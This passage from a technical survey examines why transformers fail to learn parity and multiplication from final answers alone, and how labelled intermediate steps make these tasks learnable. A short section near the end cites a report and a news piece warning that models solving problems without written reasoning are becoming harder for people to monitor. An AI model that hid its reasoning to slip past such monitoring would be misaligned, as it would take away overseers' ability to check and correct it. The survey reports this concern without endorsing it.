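Staircases are defined for independent inputs and sums of products, which excludes most reasoning tasks. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, therefore propose a measure for any sequence of tokens, the symbols that a transformer reads. The globality degree of a task is the smallest number of input positions that together reveal something about the label, when the learner also knows how often each token occurs in the whole input. More exactly, it is the size of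 the smallest set $S$ of positions for which

$$I(X[S], \hat{P}_X;\, Y) \ge \frac{1}{n^{c}}$$

for some constant $c$. Here $n$ is the length of the input, $X[S]$ are the tokens at the chosen positions, $\hat{P}_X$ is the count of each token and $Y$ is the label. The mutual information $I$ measures how much the first two reduce uncertainty about the third, through any kind of dependence.

A parity of $k$ out of $n$ bits has globality $k$ when $k$ is at most $n/2$, because any $k-1$ bits are independent of the label. Abbe and colleagues built another example, the cycle task. The input lists the edges of a graph with $2n$ vertices, which form either one large cycle or two separate cycles of length $n$, and the network must decide whether two given vertices are connected. In the large cycle, the two vertices are always $n$ edges apart. Any $n-1$ edges look the same in both cases, so a learner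 that can follow the path for only $n-1$ steps has no information about the answer, and the globality is at least $n$.

Abbe and colleagues trained transformers with 10, 25 and 85 million parameters on this task, using 512 fresh examples per step. The number of steps needed to reach 95 per cent accuracy grew roughly exponentially with $n$. The smallest model failed to learn the task within 100,000 steps once $n$ reached 7. On a similar question about random graphs with 24 vertices and 24 edges, a transformer exceeded 80 per cent accuracy after about 2,000 steps, but further tests suggested that it had not learned to follow paths. Vertices with many edges are more likely to be connected, so the number of edges correlates with the label and the network could use it as a shortcut.

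Their main claim is a conjecture that a standard transformer can efficiently learn to do slightly better than chance if and only if the globality degree stays constant as the input grows. They prove only that high globality prevents learning in one variant of the cycle task, where the input contains either one cycle of length $3n$ or three of length $n$. The proof uses gradients averaged over all inputs, with limited precision or added noise.

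The parity of the whole input is a difficult case for the other half of the conjecture, that low globality makes a task learnable. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) points out that this task has low globality, because the token counts alone determine the parity. Yet the transformers of Altabaa and colleagues could not fit their training data on it. This does not strictly refute the conjecture, which concerns transformers with random position codes and attention in both directions, but it suggests that information in the token counts can still be hard for a network to extract.

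### Multiplication without written steps

Multiplying two four-digit numbers is a more familiar composed task. Number the digits from the right, starting at 0, and call the digits of the two factors $a_i$ and $b_j$. Long multiplication finds digit $m$ of the answer from a running sum $\hat{c}_m$:

$$\hat{c}_m = \sum_{i+j=m} a_i b_j + \left\lfloor \frac{\hat{c}_{m-1}}{10} \right\rfloor, \qquad c_m = \hat{c}_m \bmod 10$$

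The second term of the sum is the carry from the previous digit. For 12 × 34, the running sums are 8, 10 and 4, so the digits from right to left are 8, 0 and 4, and the answer is 408.

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained a two-layer transformer from scratch on 80,800 such problems, giving it only the final answers. It solved about 1 per cent of both training and new problems, and got about 81 per cent of individual digits right. More training did not help, and a 12-layer model did no better. The same two-layer network reached 100 per cent when they first trained it with written steps and then gradually removed them, a method that *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) analyses for parity. The network also reached 99 per cent without written steps when an additional loss trained it to predict the running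 sums.

When the network trained on final answers alone, it first learned the two lowest digits and the highest one, and later the third-lowest. It never learned the four digits in between. Lost gradient signal is a plausible explanation. The last digit of a sum is like parity, but with ten possible values instead of two. If even one of the added numbers is unknown and its last digit is equally likely to be any of the ten, the other numbers give no information about the last digit of the sum. The middle digits combine the most terms. However, the last digits of products of two digits are not all equally likely, so some of the signal remains.

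The measurements do not show that lost signal is the cause. Bai and colleagues recorded the loss and gradient size for each digit. The middle digits still received gradients after the others had reached zero loss, but their own loss stopped falling. They interpret this as a local optimum that lacks the necessary connections between distant digits. Gradient size alone cannot show whether lost signal is responsible, and they did not estimate a signal-to-noise ratio or compare different targets. Ordinary multiplication is also a single target, with no obvious set of other targets to compare it with.

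The digit accuracy also suggests that some signal remained. If the 81 per cent is an average over all eight digits, the four middle digits averaged at least 62 per cent, even if the other four were always right. A network on a parity-like plateau would stay much closer to the accuracy of guessing, which is about 10 per cent.

Modular multiplication provably loses the signal. *Gradient Descent Fails to Learn High-frequency Functions and Modular Arithmetic* (2023) considers a learner that must multiply its input by a hidden number and keep only the remainder after division by a prime $p$. Each hidden number gives a different target. The paper proves that these targets have little correlation with one another on average and that the gradient therefore hardly depends on the hidden number.

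In *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, Wei (2026) argues that ordinary multiplication does not inherently involve distant connections. He arranged the products of all pairs of binary digits in a grid, so that each step of long multiplication involved only neighbouring cells. A network with 321 parameters learned this step from numbers of two to six bits and then multiplied 4,096-bit numbers without error in the tests. But Wei also trained the network on the correct result of every step, so it did not have to learn from the final answer alone.

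A result by Qiu and colleagues, which Wei cites, is more relevant to that problem. They raised a transformer's accuracy on five-digit multiplication from 0 to 99.9 per cent without the grid by combining several training techniques. Wei lists techniques for this line of work that include deeper networks, writing the answer in reverse order and starting with shorter numbers. Shorter numbers are easier examples, so the result does not show that final answers to full-length problems would have been enough.

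## What final labels contain that gradients fail to extract

Training on final labels can fail either because the labels do not contain enough information to identify the target, or because they contain it in a form that the training method cannot use. Parity is a clear case of the second problem. A few dozen examples are enough to identify the relevant bits, and a standard method for solving simultaneous equations finds them quickly.

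### Recovering a parity by combining examples

A wrong parity gives the correct label on half of all inputs, so each random example rules out about half of the remaining wrong candidates. After $m$ examples, a particular wrong candidate survives with probability $2^{-m}$. There are $2^d$ parities on $d$ bits, so $d + 10$ examples leave only the right one with probability above 99.9 per cent. If the learner knows the target is one of the 19,600 parities of 3 bits out of 50, 25 examples are enough. Barak and colleagues put the number of examples needed for a $k$-sparse parity at about $k \log d$, whereas a statistical query learner needs on the order of $d^k$ queries.

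Checking the candidates one by one would take far too long for large $d$. Gaussian elimination avoids the search by combining examples. If a learner multiplies two inputs position by position, the correct label of the result is the product of their labels, so the learner can make new, correctly labelled examples from old ones. Here are four examples of an unknown parity on four bits.

| Example | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | $x_4$ | Label |
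|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| B | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| C | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| D | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |

The aim is to make examples in which only one bit is −1, because the label then shows whether that bit belongs to the target.

1. A × B × C gives the input (+1, +1, +1, −1) with the label +1. The fourth bit is therefore not in the target.
2. Multiplying that result by D gives (+1, −1, +1, +1) with the label +1, so the second bit is not in the target either.
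3. Multiplying the result of step 2 by A gives (−1, +1, +1, +1) with the label −1, so the first bit is in the target.
4. Multiplying the result of step 2 by B gives (+1, +1, −1, +1) with the label −1, so the third bit is in the target.

Gaussian elimination can recover a parity such as $x_1x_3$ from final labels alone. For $d$ bits, it needs about $d$ examples and on the order of $d^3$ operations. With 64 bits, that is about 74 examples and a few hundred thousand operations, which take a computer a fraction of a second. The transformer that Kim and Suzuki trained on final labels had 100,000 examples of such a parity and learned nothing. They point out that a network in ordinary training processes each example separately and learns only from the averaged gradient. It never multiplies one example by another, as elimination does.

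Gaussian elimination depends on perfect labels. If 10 per cent of the labels are wrong, a product of 32 labels is correct only 50.04 per cent of the time, because the errors multiply as they do in the picture task. A few hundred examples of a 64-bit parity would still let a learner with unlimited time identify the right candidate, but nobody knows a fast way to find it. Barak and colleagues note that researchers believe learning a sparse parity from noisy labels takes any algorithm a number of steps that grows like $d$ raised to a multiple of $k$, and that several cryptographic schemes rely on this belief. With noise, the gap between information and computation therefore seems to affect every method, including those that do not use gradients.

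### How many examples a chain of steps requires

Elimination exploits a special structure of parity. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) studies a more general kind of composed task. A fixed rule computes one bit from a string of bits and appends it to the string. After $T$ repetitions, the last bit is the final label. The learner has to predict this label for new strings, and during training it sees either the label alone or all $T$ appended bits.

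The number of examples a learner needs depends on the VC dimension of the candidate rules, which is the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. Joshi and colleagues prove that end-to-end learning needs a number of examples at most proportional to $T$ times the VC dimension of the one-step rules. The factor $T$ arises because a learner that sees only the prompt must allow for up to $2^T$ possible continuations, and the number of examples grows with the logarithm of that number. When the steps are visible, $m$ examples contain only $mT$ strings to consider, so $\log T$ replaces the factor $T$.

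For some classes, end-to-end learning needs a number of examples proportional to $T$. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* describes a simple class of this kind. Each rule contains a hidden infinite sequence of bits. Given the beginning of this sequence, the rule outputs the next bit, and given any other string, it outputs 0. Take $T = 3$ and a hidden sequence that begins 000. The final labels for the prompts 0, 00 and 000 are the fourth, fifth and sixth bits of the sequence. These bits can have any values, so a learner has to see all three final labels. If the learner can see the intermediate steps, it can get all three bits from the prompt 000 alone.

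The paper, published in April 2026, also proves that when the steps are visible, the number of examples needed does not depend on $T$, provided the one-step rules have a finite VC dimension. The proof splits each chain into $T$ one-step examples and shows that a small subset of the original chains is enough to reconstruct a predictor that fits all of them. With final labels alone, the number of examples needed can grow at essentially any rate between constant and linear in $T$, depending on the class.

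In these results, a chain counts as one example even though it contains $T$ labels. In the hidden-sequence class, one chain replaces $T$ final labels and contains as many bits as they do. The saving in examples is valuable if collecting a whole chain takes about as much work as collecting one answer, but much less valuable if someone has to label every step by hand.

Joshi and colleagues also show that final labels often contain enough information however long the chain is. If there are finitely many candidate rules, the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of rules. A network with a million 16-bit weights has at most $2^{16{,}000{,}000}$ settings. If one of them is correct, a few hundred million final labels are enough to predict with 90 per cent accuracy, whatever the value of $T$. But the learner would have to find a setting that fits all those labels.

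That search can be intractable. Joshi and colleagues consider rules that output 1 when a weighted sum of the last $d$ bits exceeds a threshold. About $d^2$ final labels contain enough information to learn such a rule for any $T$. When the steps are visible, each one gives a linear inequality for the unknown weights, and linear programming solves these inequalities in polynomial time. If certain small circuits are hard to learn, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn this class of rules from final labels alone. The hardness of learning those circuits follows from standard cryptographic assumptions, such as the difficulty of inverting RSA encryption. The proof shows that a repeated threshold rule can simulate such a circuit step by step, so an algorithm that learned the rule from its final outputs would also learn the circuit.

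Unlike the parity bounds, this result applies to every learning algorithm, so replacing gradient descent with another method would not help. However, the theorem concerns the hardest rules and inputs in the class, and typical ones may be easier.

Language models choose each word at random from a probability distribution, so even a complete chain shows only one random draw per step. *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel, 2026) extends the comparison to this case. The learner has to estimate the probability that the final bit is 1, with an average error of at most $\varepsilon$ in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. The paper proves that learning from final bits takes at most about $T/\varepsilon$ times as many examples as learning from complete chains, if the chain learner has to be more accurate by a constant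 factor. Some classes require this factor of $T/\varepsilon$. If both learners have to reach the same accuracy, no such general limit exists.

Doron-Arad and colleagues also study a random version of the threshold rule, in which the weighted sum determines the probability that the next bit is 1. For chains of $d^2$ steps, learning takes about $d/\varepsilon$ complete chains or $d^2/\varepsilon$ final bits, up to logarithmic factors. At $d = 1{,}000$, learning from final bits requires roughly a thousand times as many examples. Learning from complete chains takes polynomial time, but they prove that learning from final bits does not, if learning parities from noisy labels is as hard as researchers believe.

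### When final labels lack the information

Final labels can also contain too little information, for example when failures must be extremely rare. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016), in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*, consider a self-driving car that may fail on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs. A car that fails twice as often as allowed still fails only once in $1/(2\varepsilon)$ examples on average. If we observe only whether the whole system succeeds, we therefore need on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ examples just to check a finished system, not counting those used to train it.

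Dividing the system into parts can reduce this number. Suppose an accident happens only when a camera misses a vehicle, a radar also misses it, and the vehicle is in a dangerous position. If each of these has a probability of one in a million and they are nearly independent, all three coincide about once in $10^{18}$ inputs. Tens of millions of examples without an error are enough to confirm each rate with 99 per cent confidence, but no feasible number of examples could confirm the combined rate directly.

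Multiplying moderately small failure rates gives a tiny one, which helps here, but in the picture task multiplying moderate correlations leaves only a tiny signal. The argument does not involve gradients and would apply equally to a learner with unlimited computing power. However, it depends on the parts failing almost independently, which Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua treat as a prior assumption. A common cause such as heavy fog could make the camera and the radar fail together, and ruling out rare common causes by observation would again take an enormous number of examples.

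### Why larger samples strengthen the lower bound

A small sample contains enough information to identify the target parity, so a proof that gradient training fails on finite data has to show that this information is not accessible through the gradients. Kim and Suzuki prove this for large parities with finite samples, when the gradients contain small adversarial errors.

Suppose that the derivative of the network's output has length at most $d^{p}$, the error in each gradient may be as large as $d^{-q}$, and the learner takes at most $d^{r}$ steps. If the sample contains at least about

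$$n = d^{\,4p + 4q + 2r + 2s + 1}$$

examples, the learner's average squared error on new inputs is at least $1 - O(d^{-s})$. An output of zero for every input has an error of exactly 1, so the learner has gained almost nothing. The exponents show how the guarantee depends on the sample. To rule out learning in $d$ times as many steps, the theorem needs a sample $d^2$ times as large. With exponentially many examples, it rules out learning in any polynomial number of steps, even if the errors are exponentially small.

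The theorem on parity becomes stronger as the sample grows, but it does not predict that an ordinary network would do worse with more data. Different parities typically have an accidental correlation of about $1/\sqrt{n}$ on a sample of $n$ examples, so the gradient on a small sample depends on the target more strongly than the gradient over all inputs does. A learner with sufficiently precise gradients could in principle use this dependence to work out the individual training labels and then apply Gaussian elimination. In a larger sample, each label contributes less to the average, so a smaller error in the gradient is enough to hide it.

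The theorem applies only to very large samples. For a gradient length of about $\sqrt{d}$ and errors of about $1/d^2$, which Kim and Suzuki use in their comparison with step-by-step training, the sample has to exceed $d^{11}$, or about $7 \times 10^{19}$ examples for 64 bits. The theorem therefore does not cover their experiment with 100,000 examples, and the network's failure there is evidence separate from the theorem.

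### Networks built to extract single examples

*Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* shows that with a batch of one, the smallest possible sample, SGD can learn parity and anything else that some polynomial-time algorithm can learn from a polynomial number of examples. The construction starts from a network whose architecture and initial weights imitate a computer. Each SGD step stores information from the current example in the weights, and further steps carry out the chosen algorithm. If that algorithm is Gaussian elimination, the network learns any parity. The initial weights do not depend on which parity is the target, and the method tolerates a small amount of noise.

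The construction does not violate the earlier bounds because they concern average gradients, in which the label-dependent parts almost cancel. Ordinary SGD uses the gradient on one example as a noisy estimate of that average, but the constructed network uses it to copy the example into memory. A further result in the paper supports this explanation. SGD fails to learn parities in any polynomial number of steps if each weight is stored with few bits and each step changes far fewer than $d/\log d$ weights, which is too few to record a $d$-bit input.

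The paper acknowledges that there may be no practical reason to run an algorithm this way, since one could run it directly. The result matters for theory because any proof that SGD fails on parity must include conditions such as ordinary initial weights or large batches.

Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, later worked out how large the batches have to be. They assume that each gradient entry lies between −1 and 1 and that the computer rounds it to a multiple of a small number $\Delta$. One example in a batch of $b$ can change the average gradient by about $1/b$, so the rounding determines whether a suitable network can still detect that change.

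| Batch size $b$ | What SGD can learn with the best possible network | With $\Delta = 0.001$ |
|---|---|---|
| Below $1/(8\Delta)$ | Anything that can be learned from examples | Fewer than 125 examples |
| Far above $\log(d)/\Delta^2$ | Only what statistical queries can learn | Many millions of examples |

With this rounding, a batch of 1,000 lies between the two limits, in a range the theorems do not cover. The same idea applies to gradient descent on one fixed training set. With rounding finer than $1/(8m)$, a specially built network can extract all $m$ examples from their average gradient. Abbe and colleagues show that averaging destroys the information only when precision is also limited.

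### Hidden progress on sparse parities

Barak and colleagues trained ordinary networks with random initial weights to learn sparse parities. The loss stayed flat for most of training and then suddenly dropped. Their measurements suggest that SGD made steady progress while the loss was flat, rather than searching at random until it happened to find the right bits.

A random search would sometimes succeed almost immediately, but none of a million recorded training runs did. Training time depended mainly on the initial weights and very little on which examples SGD drew. Wider networks would speed up a random search by letting it try more possibilities at once, but beyond a certain width they brought little improvement. The largest change in any weight since the start of training grew while the loss was still flat, and this measure distinguished real training from training on random labels.

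The gradient can identify the relevant bits even at the start of training. For example, a ReLU unit with an odd number of inputs and all weights equal to 1 is active when more than half of the bits are +1, so its on/off pattern is a majority vote. For the correlation loss, the gradient for weight $i$ is minus the correlation between this pattern and the product of the label and $x_i$. That product is a parity of $k-1$ bits if bit $i$ is in the target, because multiplying by $x_i$ cancels it, and a parity of $k+1$ bits otherwise. A majority vote correlates more strongly with the smaller parity, so the relevant weights receive larger gradients. Barak and colleagues call this difference in correlation a Fourier gap.

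| Target | Size of gradient, relevant weight | Size of gradient, irrelevant weight |
|---|---|---|
| 2 bits out of 9 | 0.14 | 0.020 |
| 4 bits out of 51 | 0.0011 | 0.00007 |

An accurate enough estimate of this one gradient therefore reveals the whole set, even though the unit's predictions are no better than chance. The estimate requires about $d^{k-1}$ examples, up to logarithmic factors. Barak and colleagues use this to prove that a two-layer network with suitable ±1 initial weights learns sparse parities when the batches contain about $d^k$ examples. They could not extend the proof to the Gaussian initial weights and small batches that also worked in their experiments.

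These successes agree with the lower bounds, which depend on the number of candidates. There are only 27,405 parities of 4 bits out of 30, so the bound from orthogonality allows a typical signal of up to 1/166 in units where $G = 1$. Statistical query bounds also permit learning with about $d^k$ queries, which is polynomial in $d$ for fixed $k$. SGD came fairly close to this limit on small problems, but its training time grew more steeply on larger ones. For 8 bits out of 64, with 4.4 billion candidates, the same mechanism would need a far more accurate gradient.

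Barak and colleagues also trained networks with repeated passes over samples of far fewer than $d^k$ examples. Some of these networks first memorised their training examples while performing at chance on new ones, then much later began to predict new examples correctly, an effect called grokking. SGD can therefore learn from fewer examples than a single pass through fresh data would require, but it needs more computation.

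### Models that answer without written steps

Recent language models can solve surprisingly hard problems without showing their working. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models before their release, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that allow people to check models' behaviour are weakening. According to a Chinese news report on these tests, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing out any steps, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For earlier models, the figure was at most about 6 minutes.

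This does not contradict the theorems, which concern learning an unknown target from final labels alone. Language models are first pretrained on a lot of text, including many worked solutions, so they may already be able to solve the sub-problems and combine the results. A model can also learn from written steps and later answer without them, as Bai and colleagues' small transformer did with four-digit multiplication.

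## Training on the intermediate steps

To learn the parity of 32 unknown bits out of 64 from final labels alone, a network must find the right set of bits among $1.8 \times 10^{18}$ possibilities. Labels for intermediate steps split this search into many small ones. The usual split is a binary tree of two-bit products.

Suppose 8 of 16 bits determine the final label. We multiply these bits in pairs, then multiply the results in pairs, and continue until one number remains.

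| Level | Values |
|---|---|
| Relevant bits | +1, −1, −1, −1, +1, +1, −1, +1 |
| Products of two bits | −1, +1, +1, −1 |
| Products of four bits | −1, −1 |
| Final label | +1 |

Intermediate supervision gives the learner the correct values of all seven products instead of only the last. To learn the first product, the learner has to find the right pair of bits among the 120 possible pairs from 16 bits. With only the final label, it has to find the right set of eight bits among 12,870 possible sets.

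For 64 bits and $k = 32$, the first step is a choice among 2,016 pairs, or about $d^2/2$. Later steps can also use earlier products, but the last of the 31 steps is still a choice among only 4,371 pairs. In units where $G = 1$, the bound for orthogonal targets limits the typical signal to 1/45 for the first step and 1/1,350,000,000 for the final label.

### Supplying the correct earlier steps

A product is easy to learn only if the learner has the two values that it combines. Teacher forcing supplies these values during training. When the network predicts a step, its input contains the correct values of all earlier steps, even those it would have got wrong. The network can therefore learn the steps as separate problems at the same time. After training, it has to use its own outputs as the values of the earlier steps.

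Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, proved that this method works for a simple recurrent network. The network reads the $d$ input bits and then predicts the products in the tree one by one, ending with the parity of half the input bits. With labels for every product, SGD reaches any chosen error rate $\varepsilon$ using a network size, number of examples and number of updates that are all polynomial in $d$ and $1/\varepsilon$.

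The proof first shows that each step computes a low-degree polynomial. If $s$ is the sum of two bits written as 0 or 1, then $2(s-1)^2 - 1$ is +1 when the bits are equal and −1 when they differ. An existing theorem guarantees that recurrent networks can learn such polynomials. The resources needed for learning grow exponentially with the number of inputs to each step, but only polynomially with the number of steps. Without intermediate steps, a single step has $d/2$ inputs, so the resources required by the theorem grow exponentially with $d$.

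The proof then bounds the trained network's error. If the network gets every step right when given the correct earlier steps, it also gets every step right when working from its own outputs, because those outputs are the correct steps. The probability of a wrong final answer is therefore at most the sum of the steps' error rates. If each of 31 steps has an error rate of 0.1 per cent, the final answer is wrong at most 3.1 per cent of the time.

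Wies and colleagues extend the theorem to every function computable in polynomial time. A circuit of polynomially many logic gates can compute any such function, and each gate's output can serve as a step label. As with the repeated threshold rules, cryptographic assumptions imply that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn some of these functions from final labels alone. However, labeling every gate gives the learner the result of every step in the computation. The proof also assumes a very wide network in which only the recurrent weights are trained.

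Wies and colleagues ran their experiments on a more practical network, a transformer the size of BERT-base, a language model with about 110 million weights. The target was again the parity of half the input bits. The transformer easily learned the 32-bit task with step labels, but without them it had learned nothing after more than two million training steps. They counted a task as learned once accuracy passed 60 per cent, though accuracy usually rose above 95 per cent soon afterwards.

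### One gradient step

Kim and Suzuki calculated the gradient signal for each weight of their one-layer transformer. For each step, this network takes a weighted average of all earlier values and applies a fixed function $\phi$ to it, with $\phi(0) = -1$ and $\phi(1) = \phi(-1) = 1$. Two equal bits have an average of +1 or −1, and two different bits have an average of 0, so $\phi$ turns the average of two bits into their product. The network therefore only has to learn which two values to average, which it does through its attention weights. The weight $w_{j,m}$ determines how much value $j$ contributes to step $m$.

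All these weights start at zero, so each step begins by averaging all $M$ earlier values equally. The average is usually close to zero, where $\phi(z) \approx -1 + cz^2$ for some constant $c$. With the squared loss, the part of the gradient for $w_{j,m}$ that depends on the correct value $x_m$ is approximately

$$-\frac{2c}{M^2} \sum_{i} \mathbb{E}\left[x_m\, x_j\, x_i\right]$$

The label $x_m$ is the product of two earlier values. If $x_j$ is one of them, then $x_m x_j x_i$ is always 1 when $x_i$ is the other, and the sum is 1. If $x_j$ is not one of them, all the terms average to zero. The two correct weights therefore have a gradient of about $-2c/M^2$, and the others have almost none. Since $M$ is between $d$ and $2d$, this signal is of order $d^{-2}$. It is about 0.002 for the first step of a 64-bit problem with the $\phi$ from the paper's experiment.

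A single update with a learning rate slightly above $d^2$ raises the two correct weights enough that they receive nearly all the attention, while the others barely change. With teacher forcing, this happens for every step in the tree at once, so one update is enough to learn any parity.

The theorem requires $d$ to be large and the number of examples to exceed $d^2$ by a factor of a small power of $d$, so that accidental correlations don't hide the signal. It still holds with adversarial gradient errors of slightly less than $d^{-2}$. The architecture also makes the task easier, because $\phi$ already multiplies and the attention depends only on position.

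### Errors passed down the chain

Kim and Suzuki also studied training without teacher forcing, where the loss still compares every step with its label but the network computes each step from its own earlier outputs. These outputs are useless at the start of training because each step averages many bits, gets a result near zero and outputs about −1 for almost every input.

Steps on the lowest level can still learn, because they read the input bits directly. Higher steps receive almost constant values, so their gradients don't show which values to combine. Until the lower levels work, the higher steps may change their weights in the wrong direction. An error can also more than double at each level as it passes up the tree, because $\phi$ rises from −1 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, so its slope must exceed 2 somewhere.

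To limit this growth, Kim and Suzuki let each step use only values from lower levels. For $k = 32$, an error then passes through at most five levels instead of up to 31 steps. They also add a consistency filter, which runs the network on extra unlabeled random inputs. If a step outputs about −1 on all of them, it has not learned anything yet, so the network sets the outputs of the next level to zero. This also removes the gradients through those outputs.

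The network then learns the levels one after another. Kim and Suzuki prove that training takes $\log_2 k$ updates, or five for 32 bits, if the network also rounds its weights to whole numbers after each update. The filter checks only whether a step's output is still constant, not whether the step is correct.

They compared four training methods on the parity of 32 bits out of 64, including the failed attempt with final labels alone. Each method made 350 passes through 100,000 examples, with smaller steps than in the theorems.

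| Method | Labels used | Earlier steps used in training | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final label only | Final | The network's own | No learning |
| Plain self-generated steps | All | The network's own | Step loss fell, then training became unstable; final loss never improved |
| Teacher forcing | All | Correct ones | Solved |
| Self-generated steps with filter | All | The network's own, after filtering | Solved, one level at a time |

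The plain method had all the step labels and learned some of the steps, but it failed on the final label because the last product can't be predicted until every level below it is correct. With teacher forcing, too, the final loss fell sharply only after the average loss on the steps was nearly zero. The plain method solved the parity of 8 bits but not of 16 or 32, so passing errors up the chain becomes a serious problem only in deeper trees.

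A drawback of teacher forcing is that it never trains the network to recover from its own mistakes. The bound by Wies and colleagues limits the effect of these mistakes when every step is nearly perfect and the chain is no longer than in training. *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?* (2026) analyses models that continue for more steps than they saw in training, and finds that numerical errors can grow in two ways. If each step adds a similar error that later steps do not correct, the total error grows linearly with the number of steps and the squared error grows quadratically. If each step multiplies the existing error, the error grows exponentially.

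### Fewer examples

Step labels can also reduce the number of examples a network needs. *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2024) replaces the tree with a chain of running products, where each step multiplies the previous result by one new bit. When the previous result is known, the network has to find only the new bit, so it chooses among $d$ bits instead of about $d^2/2$ pairs.

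A simplified one-layer transformer can provably learn from a number of examples roughly proportional to $d$ when it sees the intermediate steps. Without them, it needs a number exponential in $k$. The proof of this lower bound assumes that training makes only a fixed number of passes over the data and that the weights occupy less than about $dk$ bits of memory. Such a network cannot store enough information about past examples to work out which bits matter. The proof does not use adversarial errors. Both results apply when $k$ is slightly smaller than $d$.

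In the experiments, a transformer with one layer and one attention head was trained with step labels and learned parities of $k$ bits out of 100, for $k$ from 20 to 100. The number of examples it needed grew roughly in proportion to $k$. Without step labels, training reached the limit of ten million examples without learning even a four-bit parity.

Repeating the same examples helped networks without step labels, but they still trained much more slowly than networks with them. On parities of 6 bits out of 20, most designs without step labels reached perfect accuracy after up to 1,000 passes through 10,000 examples, while five passes were enough with step labels. Wen and colleagues found that a four-layer transformer without step labels learned this task from 50,000 repeated examples but failed with a million. This fits the earlier observation that the gradient on a small sample depends more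 strongly on the target, although they did not test that explanation.

Lintilhac and Shaikh compare upper bounds on the error for the parity of a whole string. With running products, each step combines only two bits, and the bound grows linearly with the length of the string, compared with at least exponentially without the steps. Both bounds again assume a suitably flat solution, and a larger upper bound does not prove that the actual error is larger.

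### Written steps in larger transformers

Outside parity, step labels can help even when a network easily fits the final answers. In *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025) trained 12-layer transformers from scratch on facts about 1,000 invented entities. The training data included separate facts about every entity, but questions that combined facts about only 90 per cent of them. The table gives the percentage of correct results on such questions about the other 10 per cent.

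| Task | Answer, trained without steps | Answer, trained with steps | Written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the highest or lowest of three entities | 91 | 96 | 95 |
| Sort three entities | 18 | 92 | 99 |
| Sort four entities | 4 | 83 | 98 |
| Follow two links | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Find the entity that meets two conditions | 0 | 1 | 93 |

Both kinds of model scored 100 per cent on questions about the familiar entities, so the final answers gave a usable gradient. The models trained without steps failed because what they learned did not carry over to new entities. The last task also shows that correct steps are not always enough. Many entities can meet each condition, and the model still had to find the one that met both. Pengmei and colleagues attribute the failure to the extra computation this requires.

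In the multiplication experiment by Bai and colleagues, one small transformer first learned with written steps and later answered without them. It stored products of digit pairs in its first layer and retrieved them in its second. Its attention formed a pattern like a binary tree, which the network trained only on answers lacked. The network that learned to predict running sums developed a similar pattern.

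*Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* applies the same gradual removal of steps to a parity tree, from the lowest level upwards. For 32 bits, training first hides 16 of the products, then 24, 28 and 30. At each stage, another layer of the transformer has to compute the newly hidden values.

### Fine-tuning language models on reasoning

The evidence from pretrained language models is less clear, because these models can already perform many of the steps. *MathShikkha* (2026) compares answer-only and step-by-step fine-tuning of small models on mathematics problems in Bangla. The models trained on steps answered about 44 to 48 per cent of the problems correctly, but human evaluators did not find their steps measurably more valid than the original model's. The evaluators could not assess the reasoning of the models trained only on answers, because those models wrote no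 steps.

Training on the reasoning text can even make results worse. *Execution-First Synthetic Tool-Use Trace Generation for LLM Agents* (2026) fine-tunes language models to answer questions using software tools. One version trains on the reasoning, the tool calls and the answer, while the other leaves the reasoning out of the loss. The second version did better on every reported measure at both model sizes. Both versions trained on the tool calls, which are also intermediate steps, so the result is evidence against imitating this particular reasoning text, not against intermediate supervision in general.

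The structure of the reasoning seems to matter more than whether every detail is correct. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) reports that deleting steps from the fine-tuning solutions, shuffling them or replacing them with steps from other problems reduced accuracy far more than errors within the steps did. As more steps were deleted, accuracy fell back to its level before fine-tuning. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) likewise concludes that models can learn to reason from flawed examples.

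The parity tree suggests one reason why training can tolerate some wrong step labels. If a random tenth of the labels are wrong, the average of $x_m x_j x_i$ for the correct pair falls from 1 to 0.8 on the lowest level. On higher levels, where the two inputs also come from faulty labels, it falls to $0.8^3$, or about 0.5. The signal is still easy to detect. Deleting a level does more harm, because the next step must then combine four unknown values instead of two.

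### Choosing and ordering the steps

Having to know a good decomposition in advance limits the method most when the target is a hidden parity. Anyone who can label the tree already knows which bits matter, so they don't need a network to find them. The method is more useful when people can carry out the steps but cannot write down a rule for them, as when they read digits on a receipt.

The steps also need to come in a suitable order. In *Discovering Learning-Friendly Generation Orders for Sequential Computation*, Sato, Kawamoto and Kera (2025) tested this on six tasks in which each value depends on the one before it. In one task, the rule is $y_i = \max(x_i + y_{i-1},\, 0)$, starting from $y_1 = x_1$. For the inputs 3, −5 and 4, the values are 3, 0 and 4. Each step needs one addition in this order, but in reverse order the network has to produce the last value first, which requires the whole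 computation.

On sequences of 20 values, transformers trained in the forward order got the entire sequence right in at least 99.6 per cent of tests on every task. Those trained on the same labels in reverse order did so in 0.1 to 9.4 per cent.

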